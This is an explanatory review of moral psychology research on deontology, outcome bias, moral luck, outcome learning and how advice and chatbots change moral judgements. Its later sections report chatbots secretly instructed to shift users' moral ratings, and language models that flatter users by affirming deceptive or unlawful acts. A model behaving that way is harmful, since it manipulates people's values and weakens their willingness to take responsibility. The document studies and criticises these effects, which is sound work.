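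The researchers think these answers fit threshold deontology, the view that moral rules count against an act but can be outweighed by a large enough benefit. The approval score can produce the same pattern if the rule weight applies once for each person killed. With a weight of 1 per victim, in addition to the death itself, a person approves only when the plan saves more than twice as many people as it kills.

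Disbelief could also produce some of this pattern. A pure cost-benefit reasoner who gave the plan a 90% chance of working would refuse to kill 99 people to save 100, because she would expect to save only 90. She would still kill one to save two. For doubt alone to explain the even split in that case, about half the participants would have to give the plan at most a 50% chance of working. That seems like a lot of doubt about a plan they were told "will certainly" succeed, so a rule against killing probably explains part of the reluctance.

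Participants are less tempted to supply their own probabilities when the scenario states them. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,019 people about plans with the same expected results. In four versions, the plan would certainly save two people but raise four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points, an expected loss of one life. On a scale from −5 to 5, average support was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0% to 25%, and −0.55 when it rose from 75% to 100%. Someone who counted only expected lives would have rated the two plans equally. Participants seemed to object to taking away the bystanders' last chance of survival. They showed no such pattern when the plan would certainly kill one person and lower the risk to eight others.

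The later experiments in Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Beyond killing one to save five*, complicate this explanation. When a plan put bystanders at risk, participants judged it by the ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost, and they treated a risk to many people much like the certain death of a few. But they departed from expected value when it was uncertain whether the plan would save people. These results are hard to reconcile, and adding a single rule weight to the expected outcomes would not reproduce both.

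### Julie and Mark

Stories about "harmless wrongs" are meant to have no bad consequences. The best known, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues asked people whether this was OK and then challenged the reasons of those who said no. Only 20% approved at first, and 32% approved at the end. Many dropped their arguments about inbreeding or emotional damage and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgement without reasons to support it, and argued that the judgement comes from a flash of revulsion.

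Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was from 0 to 100. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but gave much lower ratings to the claims that the sex would not damage the relationship (25) and that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

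The researchers then interviewed 28 other students and, like Haidt, argued against their objections. All 21 who condemned the act continued to do so, and 15 of them looked dumbfounded, because at some point they chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. But when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not accept that there would be no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

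The interviews therefore can't show whether people would still condemn the act if they believed it was harmless, because the challenge changed what they said about harm but not what they believed. The interviews also don't show that disbelief caused the condemnation. Five of the seven students who did not condemn the act also expected some bad consequences. Doubts about the siblings' relationship distinguished the two groups far better. Of the 21 students who condemned the act, 19 had such doubts, compared with one of the other seven. Students were asked these questions after they gave their verdict, so they may also have expected damage because they already thought the act was wrong.

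Ten of the 21 also gave reasons that didn't depend on harm, such as a rule against incest. Others said the act could have done damage even if it didn't, much as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. In a third study, with 53 students, the researchers asked about verdicts and beliefs four weeks apart to reduce self-justification. After accounting for beliefs about harm and people's moral standards, they estimated that almost nobody was dumbfounded. This is good evidence that people had reasons available, but weaker evidence that those reasons produced their verdicts.

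### Asking what people believe

Shou and colleagues advise researchers to give numerical probabilities alongside words such as "will", and to ask participants how likely they think the outcomes are. Without those answers, researchers can mistake participants' doubts about the facts for their values, even when using statistical models that separate the influence of outcomes from that of rules. Showing people a simulated outcome instead of describing it has the same weakness if they don't believe the simulation.

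In the doctor's case, suppose a researcher tells the observer that the brother's treatment works nine times in ten, but she privately thinks it works only half the time. Her approval score is still −0.5, so she disapproves of telling the brother. If the researcher assumes she believed the stated figure, he will subtract the harm of 1 from a benefit of 4.5 and conclude from her disapproval that she gives confidentiality a weight of more than 3.5, when the actual weight is 2.

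## Judging after the outcome is known, and learning from outcomes

The observer in the doctor's case gave her verdict before anyone knew whether the treatment would work. Suppose the doctor tells the brother, the treatment fails, and a year later someone asks the observer again. She may now say the doctor was wrong. If she had been unsure how well the treatment works, the failure is some evidence that it works less often than she thought, so her new verdict could correct a factual mistake. If she already knew that it fails one time in ten, she has learned only that the brother was unlucky. Lowering her opinion of the decision would then be outcome bias: judging a decision by how it turned out when the result was a matter of chance.

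### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students read this case twice, far apart in the list, once where the operation succeeds and once where the man dies from it. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Baron and Hershey reminded them in the instructions to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

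The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, successes scored 0.70 higher than failures. The students rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still rated the successes higher on average. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

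Twenty students is a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome and so had no earlier answer to repeat. Ratings were between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success, which is a large difference for a psychology experiment. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

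A result can still be evidence about the quality of a decision because, as Baron and Hershey explain, we often don't know what the decision maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes and we have no other information, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly. We can also learn about the odds for next time from a result, just as we learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. A judge who already knows the odds, and knows that the decision maker had the same information, can't learn either thing from the result.

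Even when the odds are uncertain, one result often justifies only a small change in the estimate. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants that one hospital study put the risk of death from the operation at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to trust either more. The best estimate before the outcome is known is 8%. A death is three times as likely if the first study is right than if the second is, so after a death the estimate should rise to 10%. After a success it should fall to about 7.8%.

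If participants had treated the death as evidence about the risk, it should have affected their ratings more when the risk was uncertain. On a scale from −30 to 30, a death lowered the rating for heart surgery by 2.8 points when the studies disagreed about the risk and by 3.0 points when the risk was stated as 8%. For a similar liver operation, the drops were 3.5 and 2.3 points. The differences between these drops are small and inconsistent, which suggests that participants were mostly reacting to the death itself.

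Gambles provide a cleaner test, because nobody can learn anything about a fair roulette wheel from one spin. Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate choices between sums of money and told them that such a wheel decided every chance outcome. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings also depended on how a declined gamble would have turned out. When the man took the $200 instead, participants rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

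Part of the bias may come from attention. A death on the operating table reminds people of the risk, which can make the arguments against operating seem stronger. Baron and Hershey found signs of this when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision was about a diagnostic test.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

The law often punishes people according to their luck. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two friends who drive home drunk from a bar in Massachusetts and lose control on a slippery road. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. Hal can expect a $250 fine, and Peter faces at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, but giving them the same punishment also seems wrong, because a $250 fine would seem too light for killing a girl and prison too harsh for hitting a tree.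 Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck.

To find out which judgements depend on luck, Cushman varied three things in a set of short stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, either thinks her welding will burn it or doesn't, and either burns it or doesn't. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was in stories like this, and another 160 rated how much blame the person deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained:

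| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believed would happen | 62% | 50% |
| What the person wanted to happen | 21% | 13% |
| What happened | 3% | 22% |

Beliefs mattered most for judgements of both wrongness and blame, but the outcome mattered much more for blame than for wrongness. In further experiments, Cushman found that judgements of whether an act was permissible followed the pattern for wrongness, while judgements of punishment followed the pattern for blame.

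He proposes that people make two separate assessments. In one, they start with the action and consider what the person believed and wanted. In the other, they start with a harm and look for whoever caused it. Judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the first, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. An odd result supports this account. People judged someone who tried and failed to cause a harm more leniently if the victim suffered it anyway, from an unrelated cause, than if the victim escaped it. Perhaps a harm makes people look for its cause, and they partly excuse the would-be attacker when they find that he didn't cause it.

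The 3% figure is consistent with the large effect in the surgery cases. Cushman's stories ranged from innocent accidents to deliberate injuries, so differences in what the characters believed and wanted accounted for most of the variation in ratings. In each pair of surgery cases, only the outcome differed.

### Seeing both outcomes side by side

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, wrote a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son standing near a full bath while she answers the phone. She returns five minutes later. In one version, the mother is called Beth and her son is still standing there. In the other, she is called Anna and her son has drowned. The researchers gave 196 people one version and another 95 people both. The gaps below show how much more harshly people judged Anna, in standard deviations:

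| Judgement | Gap when people saw one version | Gap when people saw both | Share who judged both mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she was | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserved | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The gaps for permissibility could be due to chance. For wrongness and blame, a small minority produced the gap that remained when people saw both versions. Another 89 people rated their agreement with statements comparing the two mothers. About 87% agreed that the mothers had acted equally wrongly, and the same share agreed that they were equally blameworthy, but only 52% agreed that they deserved the same punishment.

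People who rate two similar cases together may also want to look consistent, which could hide some of their real opinion. But their answers match the principles people state in the abstract. In the earlier surveys that Kneer and Machery review, between 63% and 90% of people denied that luck should make this kind of moral difference. Most of Baron and Hershey's eight students said much the same about the quality of decisions. For most people, then, outcome bias about wrongness seems to be a mistake by their own standards rather than a sign of what they value.

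Many people seem to think that outcomes should affect punishment, since about half wouldn't endorse equal punishment even when comparing the two mothers directly. Baron and Hershey defend this view on practical grounds. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, the severity of the damage is a clue to how careless they were, and a general rule of punishing worse results more may set clearer precedents. The findings on blame are mixed. Cushman's participants treated it like punishment, while Kneer and Machery's treated it like wrongness.

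Kneer and Machery also investigated why people who see only one outcome judge the unlucky mother more harshly. They gave one version to each of 566 people, asked for a verdict, and then asked what the mother had known and how likely an accident had been. People thought Anna and Beth had known and expected about the same, so there was no sign that they had inferred a guilty mind from a bad result, which Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, calls backwards inference. But they put the chance of an accident at 59% in Anna's case and 47% in Beth's, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have realised the danger. Statistically, these differences accounted for part of the gap in verdicts. However, people estimated the probability after giving their verdict, so some may have chosen a number to match it.

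The higher estimate for Anna isn't necessarily an error. Nobody had told participants the risk, so the drowning was some evidence that it was high. Someone who thinks every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely would start with an estimate of 50%, and should raise it to 67% after one accident or lower it to 33% after one uneventful bath. So a difference of 12 points could be a sensible response to the evidence. But negligence, in law and in most ethical theories, depends on the risk as it stood at the time. The drowning may show that leaving the boy was dangerous without showing that Anna had any more reason than Beth to realise it.

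In ordinary life, people rarely see what would have happened otherwise. Someone who rates an AI system's advice after seeing its results rarely sees this either.

### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

People also see the results of their own choices, and a run of good or bad results may change how they approach the next decision. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, studied this in four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Participants made 13 choices in a series of realistic dilemmas where a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. They saw the consequences of each choice before moving on to the next dilemma.

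In *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 387 participants, two groups faced the same kind of conflict between rules and results. For one group, cost-benefit choices consistently led to good outcomes and choices that followed the rule led to bad ones. For the other group, it was the reverse.

Across the four experiments, participants' choices shifted towards the strategy that had produced better consequences. In the earlier version, their ratings of how morally right the options were also changed, and they were not aware of having changed. A problem with sacrificial dilemmas is that participants doubt the promised results. In these experiments, participants responded to the results they saw, so they must have taken them at least partly seriously.

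Participants could learn a narrow lesson or a general one. Someone who lies to spare a friend's feelings and sees it go badly might draw the narrow lesson that this sort of lie is a bad idea, or the general lesson that it is a bad idea to break rules for the sake of good results. Only the general lesson would help her in a dilemma about something else. Maier and colleagues fitted mathematical models of learning to participants' choices and found that many had learned about the strategies in general. They call this metacognitive learning because people are learning how to decide.

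The change also carried over to other tasks. In the earlier version, it affected answers to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a general questionnaire about moral views that includes questions on harming some people for the greater good. The 2026 study reports effects on participants' moral convictions outside the experiment and on donation decisions with real stakes.

### Two ways to learn from a result

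Suppose you tell a friend honestly that her outfit is out of style. Before she can reply, she reads an upsetting text message, and when she looks up she is angry. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish two ways of learning. In model-based learning, a person learns what leads to what, so you would realise that the text message probably caused the anger and carry on being honest. In model-free learning, a person comes to value a choice more or less depending on what followed it, so you would be less honest next time because your friend was angry after you were honest.

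A simple formula describes how the mark changes:

new mark = old mark + learning rate × (result − old mark)

A good result counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the mark. With a learning rate of 0.3, a good result raises a mark of 0 to 0.3, and a second good result raises it to 0.51. The second increase is smaller because the good result is less surprising.

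Both kinds of learning usually lead to the same choice, so Tahmasebi and colleagues designed a task in which they sometimes conflict. The 130 participants imagined controlling a railway junction as a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens approached. On one track, the wagon might contaminate a reservoir and infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of its victims. The other track was closed, and the wagon might kill a colleague working there. On either track, the wagon might also do no harm. Moral rules favoured the reservoir, because they forbid killing the colleague and ignoring the closure sign. Cost-benefit reasoning favoured the closed track, where at most one person would die. Participants made this choice 125 times, and in 30% of trials a computer error sent the wagon down the track they had not chosen.

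The computer's errors make it possible to distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose every mark starts at 0 and a participant chooses to send the wagon towards her colleague, but an error diverts it to the reservoir, where it harms no one. A model-free learner raises the mark for her choice to 0.3 and is more likely to repeat it. A model-based learner raises the mark for the reservoir track to 0.3 instead, because the wagon ended safely there. Since the computer obeys seven times in ten, choosing the reservoir is now worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to her and choosing the colleague's track is worth 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so she is more likely to switch.

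When the computer had followed their choice, participants repeated it 90.2% of the time after a good result and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error, the gap disappeared (88.6% and 88.7%), as we would expect if people used both model-free and model-based learning and the two roughly cancelled out. Purely model-free learners would have shown the same gap in both situations, and purely model-based learners would have reversed it after an error. Tahmasebi and colleagues also estimated how much each person relied on each kind of learning. The average weight on model-based learning was 45%, but about a quarter of people had a weight below 25%, and a tenth had one above 75%.

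These effects are small, because people repeated nearly nine choices in ten whatever happened. Participants also faced the same dilemma every time, so they may have learned which track or key to choose rather than a moral strategy. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to be the whole explanation, because learning carried over between different dilemmas in the study by Maier and colleagues. A sizeable minority also did not see the options as the researchers intended. When asked which track someone who always followed rules would choose, 70% gave the intended answer, the reservoir.

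Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, used a similar task with real electric shocks. The 36 participants repeatedly chose between pictures to avoid shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. The researchers delivered a tenth of the accumulated shocks at the end. As in the wagon task, a choice usually led to one place but sometimes to another. The estimated weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger.

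The difference came mainly from what people did after a shock. They were more likely to abandon their choice if the stranger had received the shock than if they had received it themselves, whether or not that choice would normally have led to it. They reacted equally fast in both conditions and responded to shock-free results in much the same way, so they don't seem to have paid less attention to the stranger. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that a quick habit of avoiding whatever has hurt others may be socially useful. But someone who learns this way will sometimes give up a good choice because of bad luck. This resembles outcome bias in judging one's own decisions, although nobody in the experiment made a moral judgment. The choice of pictures also involved no conflict between rules and results, and the sample was small.

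### Did their beliefs or their values change?

The results of the 13 dilemmas could mean that people changed their beliefs about which strategy works, or that they changed how much weight they give to moral rules. Both changes can lead to the same choices. Suppose breaking a rule might bring a benefit of 5, with a harm of 1 and a rule weight of 2. A participant who thinks the plan has a 70% chance of working has an approval score of 0.7 × 5 − 1 − 2 = +0.5, so she breaks the rule. Suppose also that she is as confident in that estimate as if she had seen seven of ten such plans work. After she sees three fail in a row, her estimate drops to 7 in 13, or about 54%. Her score falls to −0.3, and she starts following the rule although her values haven't changed. If the failures had instead left her estimate at 70% but raised the rule's weight from 2 to 3, her score would have fallen to −0.5 and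 she would also have started following the rule.

The two explanations predict different verdicts in a new case where she fully believes the plan has a 70% chance of working. She would approve again if her expectations were all that had changed, but she would still refuse if the rule now mattered more to her.

There is a good case for the first explanation. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that following rules can be a way of getting good results, and can work better than calculating when people often misjudge what their actions will cause. Someone who cares only about consequences therefore has a reason to rely more on rules after her calculations have repeatedly failed. The wagon task also shows that people take some account of why a result occurred. The chance of harm on each track drifted over time, so recent results were evidence about which track was safer, and participants had reason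 to change their choices even if their values stayed the same.

The changes outside the dilemmas are the best evidence that values changed. In the earlier version of their study, Maier and colleagues treat the shift on the general questionnaire as a sign of moral learning, not just of adapting to the task. The shift shows that people learned something broad, but a participant who has watched one sacrifice after another end badly may disagree with a general statement supporting sacrifice because she expects the next one to fail too. The change in rightness ratings is ambiguous for the same reason.

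Model-free learning fits neither explanation neatly. A person who forms a negative association with breaking rules, without noticing or knowing why things went wrong, hasn't formed a better belief about consequences. She may not have made a lasting change to her values either, because another run of results could reverse the association, and she might disown it if she found out that a computer error had caused it. Insofar as such associations change her verdicts without improving her knowledge, they are a form of influence. The earlier finding that participants were unaware of their change makes this more plausible, but people can also revise their expectations without noticing.

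Participants may also have taken the good and bad endings as a hint about which choice the researchers considered right. The endings would then be more like advice than evidence. People pick up such lessons quickly. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants learned arbitrary moral rules within 30 trials by being told which answers were correct. Such a hint would explain changed answers on a questionnaire more easily than changed donations, because following it when donating costs money.

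Even if only the participants' beliefs changed, they had not necessarily corrected a mistake. They were right to expect the successful strategy to succeed again within the experiment. But the researchers had invented the results, deciding which strategy would succeed for each group, so the results were not evidence about what real donations achieve. Two people who began with the same values and the same knowledge of the world could leave with opposite views about when to break a rule, without either having learned anything about how often breaking it works outside the experiment.

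## Moral judgements changed by advice and conversation

People can change a moral judgement without learning anything new about consequences. Suppose Steve, who is stocking shelves, puts a heavy box of tins on a shelf above his colleague Nathan. He thinks the shelf will break, but it holds and Nathan is unhurt. Someone who hears what Steve expected and then what happened knows as much as someone who hears the same two facts in the opposite order.

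Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, gave 37 students in Belgium 64 stories like this one and asked how much punishment each character deserved, from 0 to 6. For failed attempts to cause harm, the average was 3.31 when the bad intention came last and 3.02 when the harmless result came last. For accidents, the average was 1.50 when the injury came last and 1.32 when the innocent belief came last, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The students had four seconds to answer after the story disappeared from the screen, so the effect may be smaller when people can reread the story.

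The order of the questions mattered more. Another 62 students rated wrongness for half the stories and punishment for the other half. Those who started with punishment gave accidents an average punishment rating of 2.36, while those who had already rated wrongness gave them 1.59. Wrongness ratings hardly depended on the order. Cushman had found that people judge wrongness mainly by what someone believed and wanted, so rating wrongness first probably got the students used to looking at intentions, and they kept doing so when they rated punishment.

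### Advice with and without reasons

In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people advice about moral dilemmas, with or without an ethical justification. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, others from a human adviser. In both cases, participants accepted advice without a justification as readily as advice with one. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma. Someone torn between two bad options may welcome any reason to stop deliberating.

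In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked whether people who follow a chatbot's moral advice are deferring to it or are convinced by its reasons. We defer to a physicist who tells us there are more than four phases of matter, because we can't check. But if a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike is a poor choice for a flat, paved commute, we can see for ourselves that she is right.

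Landes and colleagues ran three experiments on everyday choices between self-interest and helping others, similar to deciding whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. In the first, participants read advice written by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They trusted the advice more when they thought a human philosopher had written it, but it persuaded them equally either way. In the second, participants dealt with a language model that had just given either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. The quality of that earlier advice made no detectable difference to how far they followed the model's next recommendation. In the third, the recommendation came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people defer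 to each reply as long as it seems good enough.

Participants may have paid more attention to reasons than this suggests. People already know why it is kind to give away the last slice, so a recommendation without reasons may bring the reason to mind, and spelling it out would add little. Following a bare recommendation can also be sensible if the adviser is usually right. But then participants should have given less weight to advice from a language model that had just advised them badly, and there was no sign that they did.

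Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), partly replicates these results outside the original laboratory. Across four studies, AI and human advice had similar effects. In everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice changed people's choices. In nine sacrificial dilemmas, advice to follow the moral rule made people more likely to follow it, but advice to sacrifice one person for the greater good had little effect.

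### Conversations designed to change a verdict

In Hong Kong, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate eight one-sentence cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Participants discussed four of the cases with a chatbot for five minutes each. The researchers had secretly instructed it to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. After rating each of the other four cases, participants chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each case again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later. The table gives the averages for the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions on different cases and who completed the follow-up:

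| Conversation | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report effects of d = 1.58 for the stricter view and 0.74 for the more lenient one. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. At d = 1.58, the average person in the higher group scores above 94% of the lower group, which would be an extraordinary result for a five-minute chat.

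The size of d depends heavily on which standard deviation the change is divided by. The ordinary standard deviation of the ratings before and after the conversation gives about 0.95 and 0.45. Even this standard deviation is unusually small, because the stricter condition included only cases that the participant had already rated below 5. When 42 other people rated these cases in a pilot survey, the standard deviation for a single case was about 2.5, which would make the effects about 0.5 and 0.16. The changes are simpler to report in points, as the chatbot raised low ratings by 1.25 and lowered high ones by 0.4.

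The claim that the effects grew over two weeks is weakly supported. The reported values of d were larger at the follow-up, but the ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway because they are partly due to chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift in the cases followed by neutral chats, where high ratings fell over two weeks but not over five minutes. The immediate effect therefore seems real, but part of the later one would probably have appeared without any persuasion.

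The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of thinking about the case. Spending five minutes considering why the manager promoted his relative might by itself make anyone's rating less extreme, and the control group talked about cats and dogs instead. A chatbot that discussed the same case without taking a side would have been a better control. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but this is only indirect evidence.

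The researchers slightly overstate their result when they also report that the effect did not extend to punishment. Punishment ratings moved a little in the chatbot's direction at first. After two weeks this overall shift had disappeared, but people whom the chatbot had pushed towards a stricter view wanted more punishment than they had at the start.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with two chatbots they built from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall welfare. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas three times: alone, a week later after discussing each dilemma with one of the chatbots, and alone again two weeks after that. The researchers calculated separate scores for following moral rules and for favouring the best overall result.

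The two groups started with similar scores. The rule-based chatbot raised its group's rule score from −0.23 to 0.60. Two weeks later the score was 0.37, so about 72% of the increase had lasted. The welfare-based chatbot raised its group's welfare score from −0.24 to 0.60. Two weeks later that score was 0.44, so about 81% of the increase had lasted. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions without changing their values more generally.

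The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that never spoke to a chatbot and added questions about 11 new policies, such as compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. The rule-based chatbot again raised rule scores. The researchers estimate that this change lowered agreement with ten of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The estimates depend on a statistical model linking scores to policy opinions, so they are weaker evidence than the change in scores. The welfare-based chatbot raised welfare scores, but this had no significant effect on policy opinions. Lyu and colleagues had expected this result, because people who care more about results can still disagree about what a policy will cause.

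In these experiments, nobody argued the other side before the follow-up. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, suggests that this matters. In that study, a robot's advice temporarily shifted people's choices, but they often moved back towards their original preferences when they received different advice.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can also change someone's moral judgement just by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In one example from the study, reported by the news site The Decoder, someone asks whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer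 explained that parks don't provide bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, a fact that could correct a mistake. GPT-4o mostly reassured the person, praising their intention to clean up and calling the lack of bins unfortunate.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then found that even one exchange with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. An online summary of the 2025 preprint, which covered two experiments with 1,604 people, reports that people's sense of being in the right rose by 25% and their willingness to make amends fell by 28%. Percentage changes on a rating scale depend on where the scale starts, so these figures don't measure how many people changed their minds.

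According to the same summary, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. If engineers train a system on such preferences, people may reward it for changing the judgements it is supposed to learn.

### Telling influence from learning

One way to tell influence from learning is to ask people before and after a conversation what they expect an act to cause. Suppose the observer in the doctor's case disapproves of telling the brother, talks to a chatbot and then approves. If she now correctly believes that the treatment works nine times in ten, she has learned something that explains the change. If she still thinks it works half the time, a new belief about its success can't be the reason. Researchers also need to check whether any new belief is true, because a chatbot can change beliefs by inventing facts.

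Neither Teng and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues measured these beliefs, which is a serious gap for the claim that chatbots change people's values. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to bring up foreseeable harm and the number of people affected when it argued for a stricter view, and situational pressure and the chance of undoing the damage when it argued for a more lenient one. A single sentence about a manager leaves out most of the consequences, so participants may have changed their minds about what happened. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a sacrifice because they doubt the promised result, so their welfare-based chatbot could have raised welfare scores by removing such doubts. In the story about Steve and Nathan, by contrast, both groups of readers knew the outcome, so different expectations about it can't explain their different ratings.

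If people are learning from advice, better reasons should also change their judgements more. The experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues come closest to testing this, and their results suggest that advice influenced people more than it taught them. A sharper test would use facts that participants could not have guessed. One group might read how often the treatment works, while another reads an equally fluent paragraph with no relevant information. If both paragraphs changed verdicts equally, something other than the information would have persuaded people. Neither Teng and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues varied the quality of their chatbots' arguments, so we can't tell whether worse arguments would have worked as well.

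We can also ask whether the same method could have pushed people the other way. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, two similar groups discussed the same 20 dilemmas and ended up about 0.9 points apart on both scores. If both groups had only been learning the relevant facts, they should have moved closer together. Teng and colleagues chose which way their chatbot pushed each person based on that person's first rating, and people followed it in both directions. A flattering chatbot would presumably have told either person in a quarrel that they were right.

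However, two opposing lawyers can each tell a jury something true and relevant. A method that can move people toward either verdict makes the outcome depend on who uses it, but it may still inform people. The natural remedy is to let everyone hear both sides and check whether they reach the same verdict whichever side goes first. The last speaker may have a small advantage, judging by the stories about Steve and Nathan. Wolff also found that people mostly ignored advice to make a sacrifice, which shows that a method can move people in only one direction and still convey no facts.

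Finally, researchers could tell people what changed their verdict and ask whether they stand by it. Probably few of the Belgian students would defend a harsher punishment on the grounds that the intention came at the end of the story. Participants in Hong Kong could read the chatbot's secret instructions and rate the manager again. Neither study included this step. Users' trust in a flattering chatbot can't replace it, because they may not realise that the chatbot would have agreed with almost anyone.

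People's answers to this question can also mislead. Someone might reject a good argument out of annoyance at being manipulated. Another person might endorse a change in her moral judgement only because it has altered the values she uses to assess it.

### When persuasion is learning

People can change a moral judgement without learning new facts and without being manipulated. Friends, books and sermons would be of little use for moral advice if they could only supply information. Landes and colleagues think people who change their minds after weighing an adviser's reasons can grow morally, and they worry mainly about people who defer to the adviser.

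Some arguments work by drawing attention to facts that a person already knows. Suppose the observer knows that the heart condition could kill the brother but has been thinking only about the patient's trust in the doctor. A friend asks what she would want if she were the brother, and she changes her mind because she is now considering a benefit of 5 that she had left out. Her new verdict is closer to an informed judgement, the one she would give if she understood all the relevant consequences.

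Changing the order of a story also works by drawing attention to known facts. The friend's question differs if it adds a neglected consideration without making the observer overlook another. We could check this by also reminding her of the patient's distress and the promise of confidentiality. If she still approves, her change of mind doesn't depend on forgetting them. This would be a fairer test of the chatbot in Hong Kong than asking whether it had supplied new facts.

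People can also change their verdicts by reflecting on their own, without an adviser. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. In terms of the approval score, they seem to have given the rule more weight. Someone who reflects on a rule and decides it matters more than she thought may well stand by that conclusion.

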